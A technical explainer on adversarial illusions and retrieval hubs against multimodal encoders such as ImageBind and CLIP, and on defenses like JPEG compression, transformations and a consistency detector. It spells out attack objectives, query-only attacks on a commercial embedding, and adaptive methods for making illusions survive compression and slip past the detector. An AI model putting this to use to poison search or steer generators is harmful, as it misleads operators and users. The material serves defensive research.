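# Detecting and purifying cross-modal adversarial inputs before embedding

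## How images and sounds are made to embed in the wrong place, and where a defense can act

A multi-modal encoder consists of one or more neural networks that turn inputs of different kinds into vectors of equal length, called embeddings. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and one for text. AudioCLIP adds sound, and Meta's ImageBind handles six kinds of input, including sound and thermal images. Each encoder maps its inputs into a shared embedding space, where closer vectors represent more similar meanings, so a photograph of a dog, the caption "a dog" and a recording of barking should all have nearby embeddings. Search engines, classifiers, captioning models and image generators can then use the embeddings without the original files. This makes the design efficient and flexible, but it also means that an error in an embedding is passed on to every system that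 uses it.

### Why matching pairs are not very close

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The alignment of two inputs, usually of different kinds, is the cosine similarity between their embeddings.

Real embeddings are long (512 numbers in a small CLIP model, 1,024 in ImageBind), but three numbers are enough for an example. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the embedding (6, 3, −2), the text "a photo of a dog" has (3, 0, 4), and "a photo of a car" has (0, 3, 4). Their lengths are 7, 5 and 5. The cosine between the photograph and the dog text is (18 + 0 − 8)/35 = 0.29, and between the photograph and the car text it is (0 + 9 − 8)/35 = 0.03. Zero-shot classification embeds the image and one sentence per class, then picks the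 class with the highest cosine, so it needs no classifier trained on those classes. Retrieval works the same way, with a user's query in place of the photograph and a gallery of stored items in place of the class sentences.

An alignment of 0.29 is an angle of 73 degrees, which is hardly close, and yet the figure is realistic. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, measured an average of 0.29 between photographs and their correct labels in ImageBind, and 0.14 in AudioCLIP. The explanation lies in how these encoders learn. Contrastive training takes a batch of matching pairs, say images and captions, and for the i-th image minimizes

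−log [ exp(−‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²/τ) ]

where xᵢ is the image's embedding, yᵢ that of its caption, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a constant known as the temperature. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption. For vectors of length 1 the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so adding the same amount to every cosine changes nothing: it cancels between the top and the bottom of the fraction. Only relative closeness counts. With τ = 0.02, the dog caption's term in the example is already more than a hundred billion times larger than the car caption's, the loss is practically zero, and training has almost nothing left to gain by pulling the photograph nearer to its caption.

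*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) explains why training tends to leave images and texts in separate regions. Before training, the images and texts sit in two tight, well-separated clusters. Gradient descent first flattens each cluster along the line that joins them. Once the matching between the two sets is nearly one-to-one, it stops moving points along that line, and the rest of the learning happens in other directions. This leaves a constant offset between the image region and the text region, called the modality gap. The proofs assume idealized conditions, but the offset is easy to measure. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) reports that in ImageBind, a random image has an average cosine similarity of 0.014 with texts in general, 0.31 with its own caption and 0.29 with other images, so a photograph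 is about as close to an unrelated photograph as to its own caption.

The gap also makes decisions fragile. Two captions divide the space of images with a plane, and a slight tilt of that plane matters more the farther away an image lies. Chowers and colleagues shifted the text embeddings toward the images, at right angles to the directions in which the texts differ. Classifications then changed less often under random noise, while clean accuracy (performance on inputs nobody has tampered with) stayed the same. They tested Gaussian noise, rounding of the vectors and rephrased text, but not an attacker who searches for the worst case, so further tests are needed to show whether the result holds against attacks.

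### Adversarial illusions

An adversarial illusion is an image or sound changed slightly so that its embedding lies close to one target of the attacker's choosing, often a text. Write θ for the encoder, x for the original image, y for the target and δ for the change. The attacker solves

minimize 1 − cos(θ(x + δ), θ(y)), with no pixel value changed by more than ε.

The perturbation bound ε is written as a fraction over 255 because image files commonly store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. At ε = 16/255, an attack can change each value by at most 16, about 6% of the range.

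The standard way to solve this is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker runs the image through the encoder and computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the cosine with the target. The attacker then moves every value a small step in the favorable direction, returns any value that has changed by more than ε to that limit (the projection), and repeats. Zhang, Jha and colleagues ran 7,500 rounds per image. The encoder is the only model the procedure uses, so the attacker need not know whether a classifier, captioner or search engine will use the embedding.

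The main test used 100 ImageNet photographs, each with a random wrong label as its target. An attack succeeds if zero-shot classification returns that label.

| Largest change | ImageBind: success | ImageBind: alignment | AudioCLIP: success | AudioCLIP: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.07 |
| 1/255 | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.92 | 100% | 0.73 |
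| 16/255 | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 |
| 32/255 | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 0.81 |

On the same pictures without tampering, ImageBind gets the correct label 67% of the time and AudioCLIP 27%. The attacker's wrong label therefore wins more reliably than the right one does on clean images, even when no pixel value changes by more than one step. This is possible because natural alignment is weak. A genuine photograph has an alignment of about 0.29 with its label, while an optimized image can reach 0.96, and the classifier compares only relative closeness. The number of optimization rounds matters when comparing experiments. With 200 rounds instead of 7,500, illusions at 16/255 reach an alignment of 0.77 on ImageBind, and the same paper's JPEG tests use these weaker illusions.

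Sound behaves similarly, although ImageBind was never trained on sounds paired with text and aligns the two only through images. With a bound of 0.05 on the audio input, illusions reached 100% success and an alignment of 0.78, compared with 0.11 for matching pairs. With a bound of 0.005, the success rate was only 13%. For thermal images, full success required a bound of 8/255.

Generators also produce output that matches the false embedding. Zhang, Jha and colleagues fed illusions to BindDiffusion, which generates images from ImageBind embeddings. A separate classifier recognized the attacker's target in 64% of the generated images. For clean inputs, the generated image matched the true label only 42% of the time.

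Two attacks that reach the same alignment can do different amounts of harm, depending on what the embedding is used for, so a defense cannot be judged only by how far it lowers alignment. In *GapAttack*, Sawai and Zhou (2026) attacked ImageBind at 32/255, recorded each image when its alignment first reached a given level, and passed the embedding to a captioning model. Attack success rose from 44% at alignment 0.5 to 48% at 0.6, then fell to 45% at 0.7. A pure alignment attack moves the embedding out of the image region toward the text region, which a captioner's training on image embeddings barely covers. When Sawai and Zhou added a term to the objective that keeps the embedding on the image side of the gap, success at alignment 0.7 rose to 56%. The extra term made no difference for classification, where both versions reached 100%, and gave mixed results for retrieval.

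### Adversarial hubs

In a retrieval system, an attacker can affect more than a single target by making an adversarial hub, an item changed slightly so that the system returns it for very many queries, or for all queries on one topic. Hubs also occur naturally, because in spaces with many dimensions some points lie near an unusually large number of others.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues made hubs with almost the same objective as for illusions. They collected 100 sample queries, scaled each query embedding to length 1, took the mean, and used PGD to turn an arbitrary image toward that mean:

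minimize −cos(θ(g + δ), c), where c = (1/100) Σ θ(q)/‖θ(q)‖ and g is the original image.

In the three-number example, the mean of the two scaled text vectors is (0.3, 0.3, 0.8). An image that embeds in this direction has a cosine of 0.91 with both sentences, so it outranks the real dog photograph even for the query "dog". The same thing happens at full scale in ImageBind, where the mean of all text queries has an average cosine of 0.454 with the individual queries. A finished hub reaches 0.392, while correct images average 0.311 with their own captions.

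The benchmark was MS COCO, with a gallery of 5,000 images and 25,000 captions as queries. A single hub, built from 100 of those captions with a bound of 16/255, was the top result for 21,136 of the 25,000. The most successful natural hub was the top result for 102. Over 100 repetitions, the hub's R@1 (the share of queries for which it is the first result) averaged 85%, and its R@10 was 99%. The correct image's R@1 dropped from 48% to 11%, but its R@10 fell only from 81% to 80%, because the hub takes up just one place in the list. Halving the bound to 8/255 still gave the hub an R@1 of 63%, and raising it to 64/255 added little.

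Aiming a hub at the geometric median of the sample queries worked as well as aiming it at their mean. Aiming at the most central *actual* query cut R@1 to 12%, so a hub works because it lies in the open space in the middle of the queries, not because it resembles a typical one. The sample queries do have to resemble the real ones. On MS COCO, hubs made from the captions of a video collection reached an R@1 of 36%, while those made from descriptions of bird species reached only 5%. Attackers can also restrict the sample to one topic, which produces hubs that don't show up in other searches.

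When both the query and the gallery consist of images, the attack is much less likely to take the first rank. With ImageBind on a set of bird photographs, its R@1 was 5.5%, though its R@10 was still 88%. Genuine matches can outrank the adversarial image more easily here than in cross-modal search because they lie on the same side of the modality gap as the query.

### What the attacker has access to

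All the figures so far come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the encoder's weights and can compute gradients. This is often realistic, since CLIP and ImageBind are public. White-box attacks are also the usual test, because a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks access to the target encoder, so they build the input on a substitute and hope it also works on the target. For illusions, this depends on how closely the two encoders are related. Zhang, Jha and colleagues made illusions on a CLIP model with a vision transformer. These fooled ImageBind, whose image encoder descends from such a model, in 100% of cases, but fooled AudioCLIP in only 1%. Optimizing each illusion against two CLIP architectures at once kept the ImageBind rate at 100% and raised the AudioCLIP rate to 90%. Hubs showed the same pattern,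 with an R@1 of 77% on ImageBind and 0.2% on AudioCLIP when three substitute encoders were used.

An attacker with only query access submits an input, reads its embedding and improves the input by random search. On ImageBind, this took about 19,000 queries per image and succeeded 98% of the time. On Titan, Amazon's commercial embedding, whose internals are secret, it succeeded 30% of the time. Starting the search from transferred illusions raised that to 42%, at roughly one dollar per image. Hubs are harder to make this way: after 100,000 queries, they were the top result for fewer than 1% of searches on ImageBind.

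The ImageBind illusions from the query attacks stopped at an alignment of 0.26, slightly below the level of genuine pairs. A filter that rejected suspiciously close matches would therefore miss them, though it would catch an illusion at 0.96. However, almost none of these early-stopped illusions steered the image generator. When the search ran to its full length, the alignment reached 0.37 and 38% of the generated pictures showed the attacker's target.

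### Where a defense can act

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) sort most defenses for image classifiers into three groups: training the model on perturbed inputs, detecting and rejecting such inputs, and purifying them. Systems built on a shared embedding space offer a few more places to intervene as an input passes through them.

A defender can alter the file before it is encoded. Compression and blurring remove fine detail, which may remove the perturbation too. Purification goes further and rebuilds the input, usually with a generative model. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025), for example, passes images through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. These defenses require no change to the encoder and protect every application that uses it, but they alter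 clean inputs as much as adversarial ones.

After encoding, the defender has two options. The first is to embed a slightly altered copy of the input and compare the two vectors, on the theory that the alteration will move an illusion's embedding but not a clean image's, because the illusion depends on precise pixel values. This can detect an attack but doesn't repair the input. The second is to correct the embedding directly by moving it back toward where natural embeddings lie. A vector of 512 numbers is far smaller than an image, so this takes less computation than redrawing pixels.

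A defense can also act on the encoder's weights. Adversarial fine-tuning continues training on perturbed inputs so that embeddings move less under attack. It requires another training run but no extra computation per input. Zhang, Jha and colleagues expected it to badly damage performance on ordinary inputs, and they doubted that this kind of robustness could be properly defined. Some changes larger than 0.3 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) leave an image looking the same, while some smaller than 0.3 turn it into a different picture, so no single limit on the size of a change separates images that should have similar embeddings from those that should not. The argument is sound for a guarantee against every possible attack, but it is weaker at the usual bound of 16/255, which is about 0.06 on that scale.

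Finally, the operator of a search system can inspect items as they enter the index. An illusion aimed at one text is hard to detect at this point, but a hub has to match many queries, which the operator can count.

### How to tell whether a defense works

A perturbation optimized against a bare encoder often fails when the input is processed in any way before reaching the encoder. This failure is weak evidence that a defense would stop an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker can use an adaptive attack, which is optimized against the defense as well. If D is a purification step, the attacker replaces the earlier objective with 1 − cos(θ(D(x + δ)), θ(y)) and again follows the gradient. White-box access to the encoder does not imply knowledge of the defense. Sawai and Zhou, for instance, had full access to ImageBind but tested their attack against JPEG compression without adapting it.

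Many defenses spoil the gradient that an attack uses. Rounding, for instance, has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so no pixel appears to matter. This effect, called gradient masking, stalls the attack and makes the defense look strong even though inputs that defeat it exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine defenses from a single conference depended on gradient masking, and broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training, which does not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on small images at a bound of about 8/255, where several of the other defenses fell to zero.

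Two of their techniques have become routine. When a defense includes a step without a usable gradient, the attacker runs the real defense forward and substitutes an approximation when computing the gradient backward. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Since a purifier's output resembles its input, the crudest approximation, treating the step as if it changed nothing, is often enough: the attacker computes the encoder's gradient at D(x) and applies it to x. Zhang, Jha and colleagues similarly used a smooth approximation of JPEG to make illusions that survive compression.

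Randomness calls for the other technique. If a defense crops, blurs or adds noise at random, a gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker therefore runs the defense n times and averages:

gradient ≈ (1/n) Σₖ ∇L(Dₖ(x))

where L is the attacker's objective and Dₖ is the defense with its k-th random draw. This is expectation over transformation, or EOT. It multiplies the cost of the attack by n, which matters when each run of the defense is itself slow. Defenses that loop many times through a network pose a further problem, because the gradient through the whole chain can shrink to nothing or blow up.

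Athalye and colleagues also listed signs in published results that suggest gradient masking: attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them, a single large step beats many small ones, random sampling finds failures that the optimizer missed, success does not increase with ε, or success stays below 100% even when the attacker may change the image without limit. If an evaluation shows these signs, its robustness figure is not reliable until the defense is tested with a better attack. An evaluation can still be too weak even if it shows none of them.

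By 2020 nearly every new defense came with some adaptive test, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen defenses they picked, using tools that were already well known. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack built for an earlier defense. Others optimized a quantity that was a poor proxy for attack success, so even a perfect optimizer would have failed. The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced.

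Defenses that appear robust under one attack still fail under another. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested purifiers based on learned image compression and found one that resisted attacks using gradients computed through the defense but failed against attacks using substitute gradients. Another, which produces more realistic images, lost little accuracy. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge in *Position* that robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade and that many evaluations still lack rigor. Scores also depend on attack settings such as the number and size of the steps, so many papers now report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks that needs no tuning. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models once thought reliable lost much of their accuracy under it. AutoAttack makes results comparable, but because it is fixed, it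 does not replace an attack written for the specific defense being tested.

Recent results cast doubt on the 2020 conclusion by Tramèr and colleagues that such attacks cannot be automated. In early 2025, the best AI agent that Carlini and colleagues tried succeeded on 21% of real defense implementations, working from the paper and the code. *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents had invented attack algorithms better than more than thirty existing ones, and proposed this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for evaluating a defense. Its targets were language models, but image encoders are easier for an optimizer to attack because their inputs can change smoothly.

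## JPEG compression and other fixed image transformations

The simplest defense is to compress, blur or mirror every incoming image before embedding it, which any image library can do. JPEG compression is the usual first choice. Its rounding step erases careless attacks, but an attacker who plans for that step can exploit it.

### How JPEG removes small changes

JPEG splits a color picture into a brightness channel and two color channels, then cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values. It subtracts 128 from every value to center them on zero and rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns, ranging from a flat patch to a fine checkerboard. This step is the discrete cosine transform. For a block with values f(x, y), the amount of the pattern with u half-waves across and v half-waves down is

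F(u, v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) · cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] · cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

where x and y run from 0 to 7, C(0) is 1/√2 and every other C is 1. The transform itself loses nothing, since the 64 amounts, known as coefficients, determine the 64 original values exactly.

The loss comes from rounding. The compressor divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. A program opening the file multiplies that number by the same step. Steps are small for slow waves and large for fine ones, because people hardly notice errors in fine detail. A quality setting scales the whole table. The usual brightness steps run from 5 to about 60 at quality 75, and from 20 to about 240 at quality 25.

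With a quantization step of 20, JPEG stores a coefficient of 43 as 2, since 43/20 = 2.15, and decodes it as 40. An attacker's perturbation of 6 raises the coefficient to 49, but 49/20 = 2.45 still rounds to 2, so the decoded value is still 40 and compression has removed the perturbation. A perturbation of 8 raises the coefficient to 51, and 51/20 = 2.55 rounds to 3, so the decoded value is 60 and compression has enlarged the attacker's change from 8 to 20.

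Such changes barely alter the picture. Each wave pattern has a height of at most ¼, so adding 8 to one coefficient moves no pixel value by more than 2 levels out of 255, far inside the usual bound of 16. An attacker who moves every value in a block by the full 16 levels, up or down, changes the 64 coefficients by a root mean square of 16, because the transform preserves the sum of squares. In photographs, most coefficients for fine patterns are close to zero, and JPEG rounds them back to zero unless the perturbation moves them by more than half a step. At quality 25, the step is 32 or more for 56 of the 64 brightness coefficients, so most of a 16/255 perturbation disappears unless the attacker concentrates it in a few patterns. At quality 75, the steps are four times smaller, so much more of the perturbation survives.

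### Attacks made without JPEG in mind

Zhang and colleagues took illusions optimized against the bare ImageBind and AudioCLIP encoders at 16/255 and compressed them with JPEG before embedding. The attack's success rate in zero-shot classification fell from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP. The AudioCLIP rate stayed that high even though the average alignment with the target after compression was 0.07, the same as between an untouched photograph and a random label. Zero-shot classification depends only on how the labels' alignments compare, so what remained of the perturbation had presumably also pushed the embedding away from the competing labels.

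JPEG did less well in other tests, even though the attackers there also didn't account for compression. Sawai and Zhou compressed ImageBind illusions at quality 75 and passed the embeddings to a captioning model. The attack's highest success rate dropped from 48% to 31%, and its average over five levels of alignment from 39% to 23%. Their perturbation bound was 32/255, which doubles the typical change in a coefficient and pushes more coefficients across a rounding boundary. They also counted a caption as a success if the target was among its ten closest labels out of 1,000, which is a looser test than requiring the target to be the closest.

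The benefit of JPEG compression also depends on the network's architecture. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) attacked two ordinary image classifiers on a set of ten easy classes, using JPEG at quality 25 as the defense. Against perturbations of 8/255, compression kept a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, at 98% accuracy, compared with 4% without it. A vision transformer reached only 56% accuracy with compression, and only 26% at 12/255. ImageBind and many CLIP models use vision transformers for images, so the transformer result is more relevant here. Stronger compression helped the transformer, but accuracy on clean images fell sharply at quality 5, so Räber and colleagues chose 25 as the best compromise.

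JPEG compression is least effective against attacks built to transfer between models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested three such attacks on six commercial multimodal models, with 100 pairs of source and target images per model. Compression at quality 75 lowered the strongest attack's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the other two attacks' rates fell by 5 and 8 points. Across six kinds of preprocessing, including median filtering, coarser color values and two learned purifiers, the strongest attack still averaged 69%. These attacks may survive compression because a perturbation that must fool an unseen model can't depend on how one particular encoder responds to exact pixel values. If so, a defender can't assume that an attacker without access to the encoder is easier to stop.

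### Illusions that survive compression

An attacker who knows about the JPEG step has to optimize through it, but the rounding leaves no usable gradient. As Räber and colleagues recount, Shin and Song showed in 2017 that a smooth substitute solves this. Write z for the coefficient divided by its step. The substitute for rounding is

round(z) + (z − round(z))³

which has a slope of 3(z − round(z))². For the coefficient of 43, z is 2.15 and the slope is 0.07. At 49, z is 2.45 and the slope is 0.61. The gradient therefore favors coefficients that already sit near a boundary, which are the ones where a small push buys a whole step.

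Zhang and colleagues added a differentiable approximation of this kind to their attack and produced JPEG-resistant illusions, again at 16/255 and with 200 rounds of optimization.

| Illusion | Input to the encoder | ImageBind: success | ImageBind: alignment | AudioCLIP: success | AudioCLIP: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | as made | 100% | 0.77 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Ordinary | after JPEG | 5% | 0.17 | 27% | 0.07 |
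| JPEG-resistant | as made | 72% | 0.36 | 98% | 0.23 |
| JPEG-resistant | after JPEG | 88% | 0.40 | 94% | 0.21 |

On ImageBind, the JPEG-resistant illusions work better when the system compresses its inputs than when it doesn't, because the attack optimized the compressed version. They work often enough in both cases that an attacker doesn't need to know whether the system uses JPEG.

The better an adaptive attack approximates the gradient, the more of the protection it removes. *Keep It Real* compared several approximations on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet classes, using a perturbation limit of 8/255 and ten steps per attack. With JPEG compression, the classifier correctly labelled 70% of clean images and 61% of images attacked without knowledge of the compression. Accuracy fell to 10% with the crudest approximation, which treats JPEG as if it changed nothing, to 5% with a smooth version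 of JPEG, and to 0.24% with the gradient of a small network trained to imitate JPEG. With 400 steps, the smooth version reduced accuracy to 0.02% on a sample of 5,000 images. An attack that tried to maximize the distortion from JPEG, and left the classifier out of its objective, had almost no effect, with accuracy at 65%. These tests counted any wrong label as a success, whereas an illusion has to match one particular text, so illusions should succeed somewhat less often.

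*DRIFT* (2026), by contrast, found that JPEG still helped against an adaptive attack. It attacked models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, using a visible patch in the scene instead of a faint change to every pixel. JPEG at quality 50 cut the attack's success to 2%, and including JPEG in the attack's optimization raised it only to 28.7%, well below the undefended level. *DRIFT* therefore suggests JPEG as a simple mitigation, though not as a general defense against adaptive attackers. But this result comes from one adaptive attack at one quality setting, and the gap in *Keep It Real* between the crudest and best substitute gradients suggests that a better attack could recover more.

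Compressing several times in a row doesn't solve the problem either. In the worked example, a second pass with the same blocks and steps would change nothing, because 40 is already a multiple of 20. Räber and colleagues reported better accuracy under attack after several rounds of compression. But *Keep It Real*, by the same four researchers, attributed most of that gain to gradient masking, because accuracy fell sharply once the attack modeled fewer rounds than the defense used.

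### What the attacker gives up

JPEG still weakens an adaptive attack. On ImageBind, alignment falls from 0.77 for an ordinary illusion to 0.40 for a JPEG-resistant illusion after compression. This is higher than the 0.29 between a photograph and its correct label, so the illusion continues to fool zero-shot classification. An image generator is harder to fool, and Zhang and colleagues tested their resistant illusions only on classification, so evidence about generation has to come from other attacks that reached a similar alignment.

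The closest comparison is their own attack by repeated queries. With the generator, it succeeded 38% of the time at an alignment of 0.37, close to the 42% rate at which clean images receive their true labels. The target was among the top five labels for 58% of the pictures. When Sawai and Zhou optimized alignment alone, the target ranked in the top ten for 24% of generated pictures at an alignment of 0.3 and for 57% at 0.4. Akbarian and colleagues instead ran the attack until the generated picture first showed the target and recorded the alignment at that point. It averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.12. If the values are normally distributed, about one image in six would succeed by an alignment of 0.40, one standard deviation below the average.

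These estimates use different criteria and can't simply be averaged, but together they suggest that a resistant illusion steers the generator between a sixth and a half of the time. That is enough for an attacker who can make many images and check each one against a local copy of the generator. If the attacker has only one attempt, JPEG provides real protection for generation but almost none for classification or search.

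### Blurring, shifting, mirroring and recoloring

The most useful comparison of other transformations is by Akbarian and colleagues, who took the ImageBind illusions released by Zhang and colleagues and applied one transformation to each image. They then embedded the result, generated a new picture from the embedding and had a separate classifier label that picture. The illusions had not been adapted to any transformation. In the table, similarity is the cosine with the embedding of the original, untouched image.

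| Transformation | Clean images: true label | Illusions: true label | Illusions: target label | Clean images: similarity | Illusions: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0% | 62% | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| JPEG | 37% | 25% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian blur | 29% | 26% | 0% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Random affine | 36% | 32% | 0% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Color jitter | 35% | 12% | 1% | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Horizontal flip | 45% | 17% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.66 |
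| Random perspective | 26% | 25% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Every transformation stops the attacker from getting the intended picture, but they differ in how much of the true content they recover. Blurring removes the perturbation almost completely, since blurred illusions embed nearly as close to the original as blurred clean images do (0.74 and 0.77). But it also removes detail that the generator needs, and the share of correct pictures for clean images drops from 42% to 29%. Blurring also reduces the share of clean photographs that an ordinary classifier labels correctly, from 85% to 70%.

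Mirroring, by contrast, discards no information and does not hurt results on clean images (the rise from 42% to 45% is probably chance). But it also preserves the perturbation, in flipped form. The flipped perturbation no longer steers the embedding toward the target but still disturbs it, and only 17% of the generated pictures regain the true label. Color jitter, which shifts brightness, contrast and hue, leaves every pixel of the perturbation in place and does worst, with 12%.

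The random affine transformation, a slight rotation, shift, rescaling and shear, gives the best balance of the six. It moves the perturbation out of alignment with the encoder and blurs it a little, and it recovers 32% of the true labels, compared with 36% for clean images. Akbarian and colleagues' autoencoder defense reaches 43% on the same illusions. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 photographs for their experiments, so a difference of three or four points is three or four photographs. The gap between the affine transformation and color jitter is large enough to trust, but the sample is too small to rank JPEG, blur and perspective reliably.

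Tests on CLIP also suggest that moving an adversarial perturbation disrupts it more than adding noise does. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) compared random noise with a transformation ensemble, which combines CLIP's predictions for several transformed copies of the image, such as flips and crops. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, noise raised CLIP's accuracy under attack from 12% to 17%, while the ensemble raised it to 79%. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of very small pictures in 100 classes, noise raised it from 0.3% to 0.6% and the ensemble to 19%. On clean images, the ensemble lowered accuracy by less than a point on three of four datasets and raised it slightly on the fourth, while noise lowered it by up to six points.

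The ensemble's results varied by around four to six points between runs, which is a lot for a security measure. The ensemble is also easy to attack in principle, because flips and crops have exact gradients. An attacker who knows about it can optimize one image through all the copies at once, without the differentiable approximation that JPEG's rounding requires. High accuracy against an attack on the encoder alone is weak evidence that the defense would withstand an attack on the whole ensemble.

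### The price in time and clean accuracy

Fixed transformations are rarely too slow to use. Räber and colleagues measured 5 milliseconds per image for a ResNet-50 alone and 8 with JPEG compression first, on a consumer graphics card. *NIC-RobustBench* (2025), a toolkit for testing learned image compression, lists 0.8 milliseconds for a flip, 4.2 for a random rotation and 0.4 for reordering the color channels. A Gaussian blur should be similarly fast. Applying a 5×5-pixel blur to a 224×224-pixel image takes about 3.8 million multiplications, while even a small CLIP image encoder needs several billion. Running the encoder on several copies takes longer, but not dramatically, because a graphics card can process the copies together. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports 3.4 milliseconds per image for CLIP and 5.4 for the transformation ensemble.

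The loss of clean accuracy is a bigger problem, and it grows as a system has to make finer distinctions. On the ten easy classes used by Räber and colleagues, JPEG at quality 25 did not reduce the classifiers' accuracy. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, *Keep It Real* measured 70% accuracy with JPEG, compared with about 80% for an undefended ResNet-50. Some models also tolerate compression better than others. *MissClick* (2026) tested two models that find the right place to click on a screenshot. JPEG at quality 75 lowered the first model's accuracy by five points (84% to 79%) and the second's by less than one. A light blur lowered accuracy by three points and less than one point, respectively. Each transformation cut the success rate of an unadapted attack from about 75% to below 21%.

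Search requires still finer distinctions, because it has to pick one image out of thousands. In their work on hubs, Zhang and colleagues tested JPEG, blur, affine shifts, color jitter, flips and perspective changes on the 5,000-image MS COCO gallery. On average, these transformations reduced the R@1 of correct images by 14.1% across the encoders. They do not say whether this is a relative loss or a loss in percentage points, but it is probably in points, because they describe a fall from 28.6% to 22.9% as "5.7%". The four encoders average an R@1 of 36% on the clean gallery, so a loss of 14.1 points would remove about two in five correct first results, while a relative loss of 14.1% would be only about 5 points.

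The benefit to the operator is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues write that such defenses fail against adaptive attacks, but they cite earlier work for this and leave a detailed study to future research. Adaptation may be harder for hubs than for illusions, because hubs have a smaller margin. An illusion on ImageBind can lose half its alignment and still be closer to its target than a genuine photograph would be. A hub is only slightly closer to the average query than the correct image is, so even a small loss could put it behind many of its competitors.

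The loss of clean accuracy would be hard to justify even if the protection were perfect. Suppose the 14.1-point loss applies to ImageBind, so that the correct image comes first for 34% of queries instead of 48%, whether or not anyone is attacking. In an undefended gallery containing a hub, the correct image comes first for 11%. By this rough calculation, a transformation that stopped every hub would improve average accuracy only if the gallery contained a hub more than about 38% of the time. That could happen on an open marketplace, where a single upload may stay in the index for months, but the operator would then do better to find and delete the hub, which doesn't reduce accuracy for other searches.

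## Flagging inputs whose embedding changes when the input is slightly altered

Compressing or blurring every image lowers accuracy for all users, because the encoder never receives the original. A detector can instead embed the original along with several compressed or blurred copies and compare the embeddings. These should stay close together for a clean image but not for an illusion. If they do stay close, the system uses the original.

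### The detector step by step

The detector needs an encoder θ, a set of K alterations a₁, …, a_K and a threshold τ. For each input x, it

1. computes the embedding θ(x);
2. alters x in K ways and embeds each copy;
3. averages the cosine similarities, S(x) = (1/K) Σₖ cos(θ(x), θ(aₖ(x)));
4. flags x if S(x) is below τ.

To set τ, the operator computes S for many clean inputs and picks the value that flags an acceptable share of them, often 5%. This requires no examples of attacks and no list of labels, so the same detector can protect a classifier, a search engine or an image generator.

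Zhang and colleagues measured these similarities for 100 ImageNet photographs, using the six alterations from the previous section. They compared the clean photographs with ordinary illusions and with JPEG-resistant ones, which were optimized using an approximation of JPEG compression. Both kinds of illusion had a perturbation bound of 16/255.

| Alteration | ImageBind: clean | ImageBind: illusion | ImageBind: JPEG-resistant | AudioCLIP: clean | AudioCLIP: illusion | AudioCLIP: JPEG-resistant |
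|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Random affine | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Color jitter | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Random perspective | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| **Average** | **0.88** | **0.37** | **0.78** | **0.89** | **0.33** | **0.68** |

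Ordinary illusions are far less stable than clean photographs. JPEG-resistant illusions are much closer to clean photographs in stability, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that these illusions defeat the detector because the two sets of stability values overlap. But some overlap is normal for any detector, and its usefulness depends on how many attacks it misses at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

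### How many illusions a threshold catches

The reported means and standard deviations allow an estimate, if the scores follow normal distributions. Clean photographs in ImageBind average 0.883 with a standard deviation of 0.07. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so a threshold with 5% false alarms is

τ = 0.883 − 1.645 × 0.07 ≈ 0.77.

Ordinary illusions average 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.14. The threshold is 2.8 standard deviations above their mean, so the detector catches more than 99% of them. JPEG-resistant illusions average 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.09. The threshold is just below their mean, so the detector catches only about 44% of them.

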